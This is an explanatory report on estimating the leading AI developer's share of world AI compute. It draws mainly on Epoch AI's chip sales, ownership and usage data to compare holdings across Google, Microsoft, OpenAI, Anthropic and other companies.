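# The Leading AI Developer's Share of World AI Compute: Estimates and Scenario Forecasts

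## What a share of world AI compute measures

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to build and run AI systems. These chips work together in data centres, sometimes hundreds of thousands to a site, and a handful of large technology companies own most of the chips. The developers of the best-known AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each use part of this capacity. Outsiders have to estimate the largest developer's share because developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have.

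The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, came with projections of its leading company's share of world AI compute. This report examines how large the leading developer's share is, how far the estimates can be trusted, whether such forecasts were right, and whether any firm is close to a majority, meaning that it owns or has the right to use more than half of the AI compute in operation. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a rough starting estimate that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate depends on many choices about what to count.

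### AI chips and their uses

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for doing the very large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic, but far less efficiently. Examples of AI chips include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and an AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

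Developers use these chips for research, training and inference. Research here means experiments, such as trial runs that prepare for a larger one. Training, in the narrow sense, is the long final run that produces the model a company releases. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do tasks. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of investor documents that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training together, and $1.8 billion on inference. Most of the $5 billion probably went to research rather than final training runs. By 2025, when OpenAI had around a billion users, inference had grown to roughly half of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

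All of these uses count towards a developer's compute. A lab with a large share may therefore use much of it to serve customers, and its share of the world's AI research could be higher or lower than its share of compute. But a lab can move chips it controls from serving users to running experiments if it is willing to lose the revenue.

### The H100-equivalent

Simply counting chips would mislead, because one chip may do several times the work of another. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), with the Nvidia H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) sets it out, is one line of arithmetic:

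H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

"8-bit" describes a format in which each number takes up eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but chips process them faster, and halving the length roughly doubles the speed. A chip's speed therefore means little without the format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speeds because developers now widely use the format for inference, and the major labs also use it for training. For older chips without 8-bit support, it uses the 16-bit speed.

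Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the 8-bit speed of Google's seventh-generation TPU as 4,614 teraFLOPs, or trillion arithmetic operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's as 1,979. The TPU is 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 runs at 1,299 teraFLOPs, so a million of those make only about 660,000 H100e. Two companies could therefore each announce a million new chips, with one getting about three and a half times as much compute as the other.

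*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses nearly the same unit, which makes a later comparison possible. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits, giving the H100 a score of about 15,800 (1,979 times 8). Most chips run proportionally faster on shorter numbers, so the two methods usually agree on how many H100s a chip is worth. *Compute Forecast* also leaves out any chip much weaker than a quarter of an H100.

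Both units measure theoretical peak speed. Real performance also depends on factors such as memory and the links between chips. A different unit would give somewhat different shares.

### Makers, owners and users

Three or more companies can have a claim on the same chip. OpenAI mostly runs its work on chips that Nvidia designs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates, and cloud companies such as Microsoft buy, install and rent out. *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, a post by Buck on Nvidia's blog, describes a cluster of over 4,600 Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud that Nvidia and Microsoft built for OpenAI's inference. Those chips appear in Nvidia's sales, Microsoft's holdings and OpenAI's usage, so adding up those figures would count them three times.

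OpenAI also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft (2026) described itself in April 2026 as still OpenAI's primary cloud partner, under an amended agreement that lets OpenAI serve its products from any cloud. Other developers have other arrangements:

| Chips | Maker (designer) | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure cluster described above | Nvidia | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Project Rainier campus, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
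| Colossus 1, Memphis | Nvidia | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, under a 2026 deal |
| Google's TPU fleet | Google | Google, for the most part | Google DeepMind, the rest of Google, and cloud customers including Anthropic |

xAI, now SpaceXAI, built Colossus 1 for its own models. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner but Anthropic as the user.

Ranking companies by the AI compute they own can give a very different order from ranking them by the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, which leaves OpenAI and Anthropic with almost none, though they are among the world's largest users. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, gets only part of it, because Google also rents some chips to outside customers and uses some for search features and advertising systems. Ownership helps determine who could withhold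 capacity or sell it to someone else. Use is the better measure of what a lab can train and run this year, so "the leading developer" here means the one with the most compute for its own research, training and inference, whether or not it owns the chips or has the best model.

### One fraction, several definitions

Written out, the share is a plain fraction:

share = compute that the developer uses ÷ compute in the world

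Both halves have to refer to the same date and the same unit. Beyond that, each leaves room for judgement.

The numerator is hard to define when one company develops a model and another runs it. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, on chips that OpenAI does not pay for and probably cannot use for research. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total, but it counts the compute used when cloud companies sell access to Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch AI estimates that this choice may change either developer's figure by around 10% to 25%. The labs inside Google and Meta are also hard to measure, because outsiders cannot see where work on general AI models ends and work on advertising or recommendation systems begins.

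The denominator depends on whether "compute in the world" means chips sold or chips running. Epoch AI's sales data track chips only up to delivery, and a delivered chip may wait weeks or months for installation. This lag matters because AI compute is growing quickly. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, a rate equivalent to about 1.7-fold growth in six months. If chips took six months to come online, a developer whose running chips equalled 6% of all chips sold would have about 10% of all chips running. Which chips to include is a smaller issue. Epoch AI covers the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which account for the large majority of the total, and does not subtract retired chips.

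### All capacity and new capacity

A developer's share of all existing compute can differ from its share of the compute added in a given year, so two analysts can report different shares and both be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world begins a year with 10 million H100e and a developer uses 1 million of them, or 10%. During the year another 20 million come online, and the developer gets 3 million. Its share of new compute is 3 in 20, or 15%, while its share of all compute at the end of the year is 4 in 30, or about 13%.

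When the world's compute grows fast, a developer's share of the total soon approaches its share of new compute, because most of the stock is new. In the example, two thirds of the year-end stock is less than a year old. If the world had added only 1 million H100e, the same 15% of new compute would have raised the developer's overall share from 10% to about 10.5%. With 20 million H100e added, as in the example, the developer would need more than 14 million of them, or over 70%, to hold more than half of the total at year-end.

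These growth rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, when the world's stock roughly tripled and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled. Published growth rates need the same care as shares, because some describe sales and others describe the stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a finding from October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock can grow faster or slower than sales. Economic models tend to use the stock. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, the key input for training and running AI systems is the stock of "effective compute", meaning hardware adjusted for better algorithms.

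A developer's AI compute can grow faster than the world's only until the developer has all of it. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world AI compute and grow a third faster than the world each year. They double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry could produce and install chips.

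### Why forecasters follow the share

Compute limits how many experiments a lab can run and how many copies of a model it can put to work. Epoch AI speculatively estimated the number of copies for OpenAI at the time of its GPT-5 model. From about 480,000 H100e for inference, along with usage figures, it estimated an output of some 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Compared with what a person gets through in a working day, that was equivalent to 7 million workers on the tasks the model could do. Epoch gave a 90% chance that the true value lay between 400,000 and around 300 million, so the figure is good for an order of magnitude at best. The frontier labs' human staff number roughly 10,000. If copies like these could do AI research well, the lab with the most compute would have more researchers than its rivals and more chips for their experiments, and their discoveries would improve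 the next generation of copies. A moderate advantage in compute might then grow into a lead that nobody else could close. Dean's projection for the end of 2027 has the leading company using 35% of its compute for research experiments and only about 6% to run a million copies of a superintelligent model.

The argument is about a lab's compute relative to its rivals', which its share of the world total only partly measures. A lab with 12% is barely ahead if the next lab has 11%, but has four times as much compute if the next has 3%. Much of the world's remaining compute is also not readily available to competitors, because it runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, or AI for images, biology and robotics, often under long contracts. Compute can still change hands quickly, though. Anthropic's 2026 deal for Colossus 1 covered about 300,000 H100e at once.

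## How the world total and its owners are estimated

No government or company keeps a public register of AI chips. Epoch AI has built a substitute, based largely on what the chip makers earned, what each chip probably cost, and which companies bought them. It estimates how many chips each maker has sold, converts them to H100e, adds them up, and divides the total among owners.

### Nvidia's chips

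Nvidia designed about two thirds of the AI compute sold so far, so errors in its numbers matter most. It is also the maker with the best sales evidence, because it reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and splits it into computing and networking. Computing revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 and $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of this came from hardware, according to the *Methodology* for its sales data. It splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia told investors about each model's sales, then divides each model's revenue by an average price to estimate how many were sold.

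Nvidia's quarter from November 2024 to January 2025 makes a good worked example. Sales of the new Blackwell generation came to $11 billion. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia earned $33,000 to $42,000 per Blackwell chip, or around $37,000 in the middle of the range, and a Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100s:

$11 billion ÷ $37,000 per chip ≈ 300,000 chips

300,000 chips × 2.5 ≈ 750,000 H100e

At $33,000 per chip, the estimate would be about 333,000 chips, and at $42,000 about 262,000. Two of the fiscal quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of the chips belong to the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI lists 201,198 for that quarter. The last few digits are not meaningful, and Epoch AI keeps them only because sums of unrounded figures are slightly more accurate.

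Price is the weakest input. Press and analyst reports put the price of an H100 between $20,000 and $40,000, and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers rather than bare chips. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI runs its model many times, each time drawing the price and other inputs at random from plausible ranges. It reports the median result and a 90% interval, the range that it gives a 90% chance of containing the true value. For one chip model in one quarter, the interval usually runs from about the median divided by 1.5 to the median multiplied by 1.5.

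Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers (the H100 and H200), worth $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so his figure equals 3 million Blackwells by the usual count. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

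The close match on Hoppers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions after the model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data, the overestimate appeared after the fix of a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended. The Blackwell count is a better test, and the model's estimate was about 15% too low. Together, the Hopper and Blackwell differences make a shortfall of roughly 850,000 H100e, or around 5% of the world total at the time, which is a good result for an estimate that starts from company accounts.

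### Google's, Amazon's and the smaller makers' chips

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, and until 2026 it sold none to other companies. It buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Broadcom's AI chip and networking revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, and roughly 65% of that came from custom chips. Epoch AI attributes around 90% of the custom-chip revenue, or about $12 billion, to Google.

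Epoch AI next estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The estimated prices include $2,700 for the small TPU v5e and $12,000 for the seventh-generation chip.

The mix of models matters even more than the price. By Epoch AI's figures, a billion dollars buys about 370,000 v5e chips, which provide 74,000 H100e, or about 244,000 of the newer v6e, which provide about 226,000 H100e. The same spending can therefore buy about three times as much compute, depending on when Google switched from one model to the next. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts to estimate the mix. When it changed its assumptions about the switches and Broadcom's margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its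 estimate of their total compute rose by 36%.

Amazon's chips have been even harder to estimate. Epoch AI first used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two Amazon campuses held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then guessed what fraction of all Trainium2 chips those campuses held, which gave a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to match, which removed more than 700,000 H100e. The estimate still excludes the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

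AMD reports its AI chips together with its ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI uses occasional disclosures, such as AI chip revenue of over $5 billion in 2024, to separate them. For Huawei, it combines other people's estimates. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch AI thinks the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. It settled on about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e (90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000). It has also added Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose 2025 sales of its main AI chip come to only about 29,000 H100e.

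In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Nvidia's share was 65.5%, close to Epoch AI's estimate of over 66% for all compute sold to date. By number of chips, Nvidia's share is only about half. At the end of 2025, the world had roughly 20 million AI chips, with a total compute of roughly 20 million H100e. The two figures match only because millions of chips weaker than an H100 happen to offset the stronger Blackwells.

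### The world total

The following totals are for compute sold by all makers. The figures through September 2024 are sums of the quarterly medians in the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data.

| Date | Compute sold to date (million H100e) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.3 | Sum of quarterly sales |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | Sum of quarterly sales |
| September 2024 | 5.0 | Sum of quarterly sales |
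| End of 2024 | about 6.7 | Implied by the tripling in 2025 |
| June 2025 | about 12 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| September 2025 | about 16 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| End of 2025 | about 20 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| June 2026 | about 31 | Implied by growth over the previous year |

When Epoch AI launched its sales data on January 8, 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents. This older figure is lower mostly because Nvidia's accounts then ran only to October 2025.

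The mid-2026 figure of about 31 million H100e comes from multiplying the June 2025 total of 12 million by 2.6, Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate of how much compute capacity had grown in a year. Sales data give a similar total. Chipmakers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and if quarterly sales kept growing at their recent pace, the first half of 2026 would have added almost 13 million, for a total of about 33 million.

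Quarterly sales have grown more slowly since the surge that followed ChatGPT's release. They rose nearly sixfold in a year, from about 90,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 530,000 at the end of 2023, but have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds that some signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. These may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026.

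The table makes the stock's early growth look faster than it was. It shows the stock rising more than fivefold in 2023 and fourfold in 2024, but it counts Nvidia's chips from zero in 2022 and includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI's summary figure is about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The threefold growth in 2025 and the 2.6-fold growth since then are more reliable, because by then the missing early chips made little difference to the total.

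### From chips sold to chips running

A chip enters the count when its maker records the revenue. For Nvidia, that is often when it delivers the chip to a server assembler, so the chip may still have to be built into a server, shipped to the buyer and installed. Nobody publishes the average delay, so Epoch AI tries two values. If the delay is one quarter, the compute in operation at the end of 2025 equals what makers had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, the compute in operation equals what makers had sold by the end of June, about 12 million.

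The best evidence comes from CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips. In May 2025 CoreWeave told investors that installation took about three months. By the end of the year, it said it had got more than 50,000 Blackwells running "within weeks" of getting access to a finished data centre. Companies have a strong reason to install chips quickly, because at $30,000 or more per chip, a company that bought a full quarter's supply in advance would have billions of dollars' worth of chips in storage.

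For late 2025, Epoch AI assumes a lag of about five weeks at CoreWeave. If every owner had been that quick, about 18 million H100e would have been running at the end of the year. But CoreWeave's lag starts when it receives the hardware, so it excludes time at the server assembler, and "within weeks" counts only from when the building and its power were ready. Other owners may also be slower. A lag of one quarter, Epoch AI's reference case, looks like a reasonable middle value, and two quarters is possible. With a one-quarter lag, about 25 million H100e would be operating by mid-2026.

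The lag probably also differs between makers. Amazon's 1.4 million "landed" Trainium2 chips may already have been in use, because Amazon said customers had taken up all of them. If so, subtracting a quarter's worth would remove chips that were running. Trainium is only about 5% of the world total, so this makes little difference.

### What the count misses or overstates

Epoch AI's total leaves out the oldest chips, because its Nvidia data begin in 2022 and its data for the other makers begin later. It also still counts chips that have been retired. The first error lowers the total and the second raises it, but both are small. The chips counted from 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.6 million H100e, so even if owners had switched off all of them, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower. Most are probably still running, since chips typically last three to six years. Sales before 2022 were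 even smaller, so including them wouldn't change the total much.

Other makers could matter somewhat more. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most of them were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft has revealed little about its own chip, Maia. Intel missed a sales target of just $500 million for its Gaudi chips in 2024. Start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq also make AI chips. Epoch AI thinks the makers it leaves out probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute in total, but acknowledges that this is partly because it expects it would have heard of any larger maker. It also leaves out gaming chips, which are poorly suited to large AI work.

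Unsold stock is outside the count too. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world total already includes these chips because Nvidia sold them, but smuggling changes who has them. It moves compute to Chinese companies, mainly from smaller cloud companies and server assemblers elsewhere in Asia.

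Epoch AI has also checked whether the industry could have made as many chips as Epoch AI counts. Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, and most need a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS that joins the memory to the processor. If Epoch AI's count is too high, the counted chips could require more memory or packaging than suppliers produced. For 2025, Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components puts the probability of this at around 5% for memory and practically zero for packaging. The check is good at catching a large overcount but less useful for catching an undercount, because spare components might have gone into chips from makers that Epoch AI doesn't track.

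For the end of 2025, the lag therefore adds much more uncertainty than old chips or missing chipmakers do. The difference between 12 and 16 million is a quarter of the larger figure.

### Dividing the chips among owners

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign because each company kept all the chips it designed, at least through 2025. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to its customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data starts with Nvidia's statements that the largest cloud and internet companies account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' estimates for individual companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres, and Microsoft presumably bought no gaming chips, so its share of data-centre revenue was about 21%. Similar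 estimates gave Meta about 11%, and Amazon and Google about 8% each.

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the biggest customers get a discount. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, then for each dollar they get more chips than the average buyer by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

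Most of the analyst figures are from 2024 or early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so Epoch AI had to update each buyer's share of Nvidia's output with indirect evidence, mainly capital spending. For example, if Meta had kept buying 11% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, just as Meta was spending heavily on AI. That seems unlikely, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. It left Microsoft at 21%, put Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and gave Oracle 7% to 8%. These shares are careful judgements rather than measurements, and Oracle's is especially uncertain because only one firm, Omdia, had published a count for it.

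For a few owners, Epoch AI has better evidence than a share of revenue. It estimates xAI's holdings from the company's data centres in Memphis. CoreWeave publishes the power capacity of its sites, which was 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI uses the power each chip model draws to convert this into a number of chips. At plausible rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. For Chinese buyers, Epoch AI adds up Huawei's chips, the chips Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls, and the ordinary Nvidia chips sold to China before the controls began.

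### Who owned the compute at the end of 2025

Google owns much more AI compute than any other owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. TPUs provide almost 4 million H100e of that.

| Owner | Million H100e | Share of compute sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | about 25% |
| Microsoft | a little over 3 (rough) | about 16% |
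| Meta | 2.3 | about 11% |
| Amazon | a little over 2 (rough) | about 11% |
| Oracle | a little over 1 (rough) | about 6% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1.2 | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | about 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | about 3% |
| Smuggled into China | 0.66 | about 3% |

The rough figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from applying Epoch AI's purchase shares to Nvidia's part of the world total, then adding AMD chips and, for Amazon, its own chips. With Google and Meta included, the total is about 14 million H100e, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of 71% for the five hyperscalers' combined share.

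Google's lead depends on its TPUs, because it buys less than half as many Nvidia chips as Microsoft does. The TPU estimate has a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. With everything else unchanged, Google would own about 22% of the world total at the low end, still more than Microsoft, and about 27% at the high end. Epoch AI doesn't count the chips Microsoft and Meta design themselves here, but there are far fewer of those than of Google's or Amazon's.

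CoreWeave's interval is much narrower, at 0.81 to 0.87 million, because of its disclosures. The smuggling estimate has by far the widest interval relative to its size.

For companies that mainly buy from Nvidia, estimates of their share of world compute are more reliable than estimates of their chip counts. If Epoch AI has the price of a Blackwell wrong, its figures for Microsoft, Meta and the world total are all wrong in the same direction, and much of the error cancels when a company's figure is divided by the total. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on ownership points out that, for the same reason, two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which has more Nvidia chips. Less of the error cancels for Google, because its TPU count comes from different evidence.

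Epoch AI counts a company as the owner of the chips it controls, even if outside investors own part of the data centre, as they do at xAI's Colossus 2. The totals are for whole companies, not for the AI labs inside them.

Most of the remaining seventh or so of the world's compute belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies like CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, and some belongs to businesses and scientific laboratories. Some of the neoclouds' chips are part of projects that governments outside the US support. Nvidia markets such projects as "sovereign AI", and they brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025.

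Ownership has become more concentrated. The five hyperscalers' joint share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. They own only around 60% of the Nvidia compute, but they also own every TPU and Trainium chip and probably most of AMD's AI chips. Nvidia's sales, however, were becoming less concentrated by the end of the period. Earlier in 2025, the four hyperscalers other than Meta accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. In the quarter to January 2026, all five accounted for only slightly more than half.

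Chinese companies' share fell even though their holdings grew almost fivefold in under two years. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a press report of Epoch AI's figures, which put those holdings at about 244,000 H100e at the beginning of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate for smuggling would raise the 2025 figure to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total, and adding the highest would raise the share to nearly 14%. Epoch AI has since made a separate estimate from customs records, which track where chips end up rather than who owns them. By that estimate, about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% to the United States.

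### Other counts, old and new

Few organisations publish comparable numbers, so independent checks are scarce. The most useful is Omdia's count of Nvidia's 2024 sales: 485,000 Hopper chips for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. These add up to 1.2 million, or 45% of the roughly 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold that year. Nvidia said in mid-2024 that cloud companies made up about 45% of its data-centre revenue, so Omdia's and Epoch's counts are fairly consistent.

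Omdia's total for all of Nvidia's customers was well below Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covered only part of the year. The two agree on who bought how much partly because Epoch AI used Omdia's figures to help set its own ownership shares. Omdia's number for Meta, at least, may be too low. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy about 340,000 Hoppers that year, though it never confirmed that it did.

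Epoch AI first attempted this estimate in October 2024, in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024). For Nvidia, You and Owen used the same basic approach as the current method, combining overall sales with estimates of who bought the chips. For TPUs, they relied on industry analysis of Google's installed capacity, whereas the current method works from Broadcom's revenue. They also measured chips by 16-bit speed rather than 8-bit. They put leading companies' holdings in the hundreds of thousands of chips; little more than a year later, Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s.

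Past revisions also suggest how far the estimates might move. The Trainium2 correction amounted to about 4% of the world total. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, an error that had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%, according to its *Changelog* for the ownership data. None of these changes would have altered the broad conclusions, though the TPU revision changed Google's share noticeably. Future corrections of a similar size would not be surprising.

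### Ownership after 2025

The 71% figure goes only to the end of 2025 because Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 were not final when it made the calculation. Later evidence is patchier, but it shows that Google no longer owns every TPU. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of supplying it with 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this would be about 600,000 chips, or around 1.4 million H100e, which is more than either xAI or CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. Anthropic could end up with 10% to 20% of the year's TPUs.

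Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs (2 million H100e) in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much compute as in the second quarter and about twice as much as in the last quarter of 2025. But total AI chip sales have probably also doubled since the end of 2025, if the recent trend held. Some TPUs also now go to Anthropic, so Google's share of the world total has probably not risen much above a quarter and may have fallen.

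## How much compute each developer uses

Epoch AI published separate models of five developers' compute in September 2026 to measure use rather than ownership. The models count every running chip available to a developer, including those that sometimes sit idle. Epoch AI believes that no other developer had as much compute in 2025 as these five, though it says it knows little about how much Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own AI models.

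Each model combines several uncertain inputs, such as a chip's power use or rental price. As in its estimates of chip sales, Epoch AI samples the inputs at random many times and reports the median result, with a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. Some input ranges are partly guesswork, so an interval may be too narrow if the modellers were overconfident.

The results, in millions of H100e, are:

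| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, and a rough estimate of DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power capacity that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, and a rough estimate of the lab's part |
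| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Two well-documented data centre sites |

### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the five developers that has disclosed its capacity year by year, in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, and projected 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats these figures as IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling and other building loads.

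The amount of compute OpenAI gets from each megawatt depends on the chips. An H100, which is a Hopper chip, accounts for 1,275 watts in a standard Nvidia server. Other computing equipment in the data centre adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. For a GB200, a Blackwell chip with the compute of 2.53 H100s, the total is 2,090 watts. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e of Hoppers or 1,210 H100e of Blackwells.

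OpenAI hasn't said which chips it uses. But it rents mostly Nvidia chips, reportedly on contracts lasting several years, so chips that it adds in one year should still be in its fleet the next. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales outside China, after a lag for installation. By the end of 2025, this gives OpenAI about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell. A simplified version of the calculation is:

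Power of 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell: 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts

Compute of the same chips: 1.48 + 2.53 ≈ 4.0 H100e

Compute per megawatt: 4.0 H100e ÷ 4,240 watts ≈ 945 H100e

OpenAI's total: 1,900 MW × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model also includes older, less efficient A100 chips, and its median is 1.74 million. OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power because its newer chips are more efficient. In 2025, its power roughly tripled, while its compute grew about 4.5-fold.

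The disclosed power is good evidence, so most of the uncertainty comes from converting it to compute. OpenAI would have ended 2025 with about 1.3 million H100e if all of the 1,300 MW it added that year had gone to Hoppers, and almost 2 million if all of it had gone to Blackwells. The true mix depends on the lag, which Epoch AI puts at between half a quarter and two quarters. A long lag is plausible for early 2025, when overheating server racks reportedly delayed many Blackwell installations for months. Uncertainty about the lag alone can lower the estimate by 17% or raise it by 16%, and uncertainty about how much power the other equipment uses matters about as much.

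OpenAI might also have meant the power of whole data centres, which can be 1.1 to 1.7 times their IT power. At the top of that range, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this reading a probability of only 10%, because technology companies usually quote IT power and because such a low figure would be surprising given how much OpenAI spent.

That spending provides a second way to estimate OpenAI's compute. OpenAI reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are totals for years in which spending was rising fast, so the modellers first estimate the rate of spending at the end of each year, then divide by the price of compute:

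compute = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

If spending grew smoothly, OpenAI was paying about $24.5 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 1.64 million H100e (90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million), which implies a price of around $1.70 per H100e-hour. SemiAnalysis found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 in an August 2025 survey. OpenAI would still have been paying for some older, more expensive contracts, so $1.70 looks reasonable.

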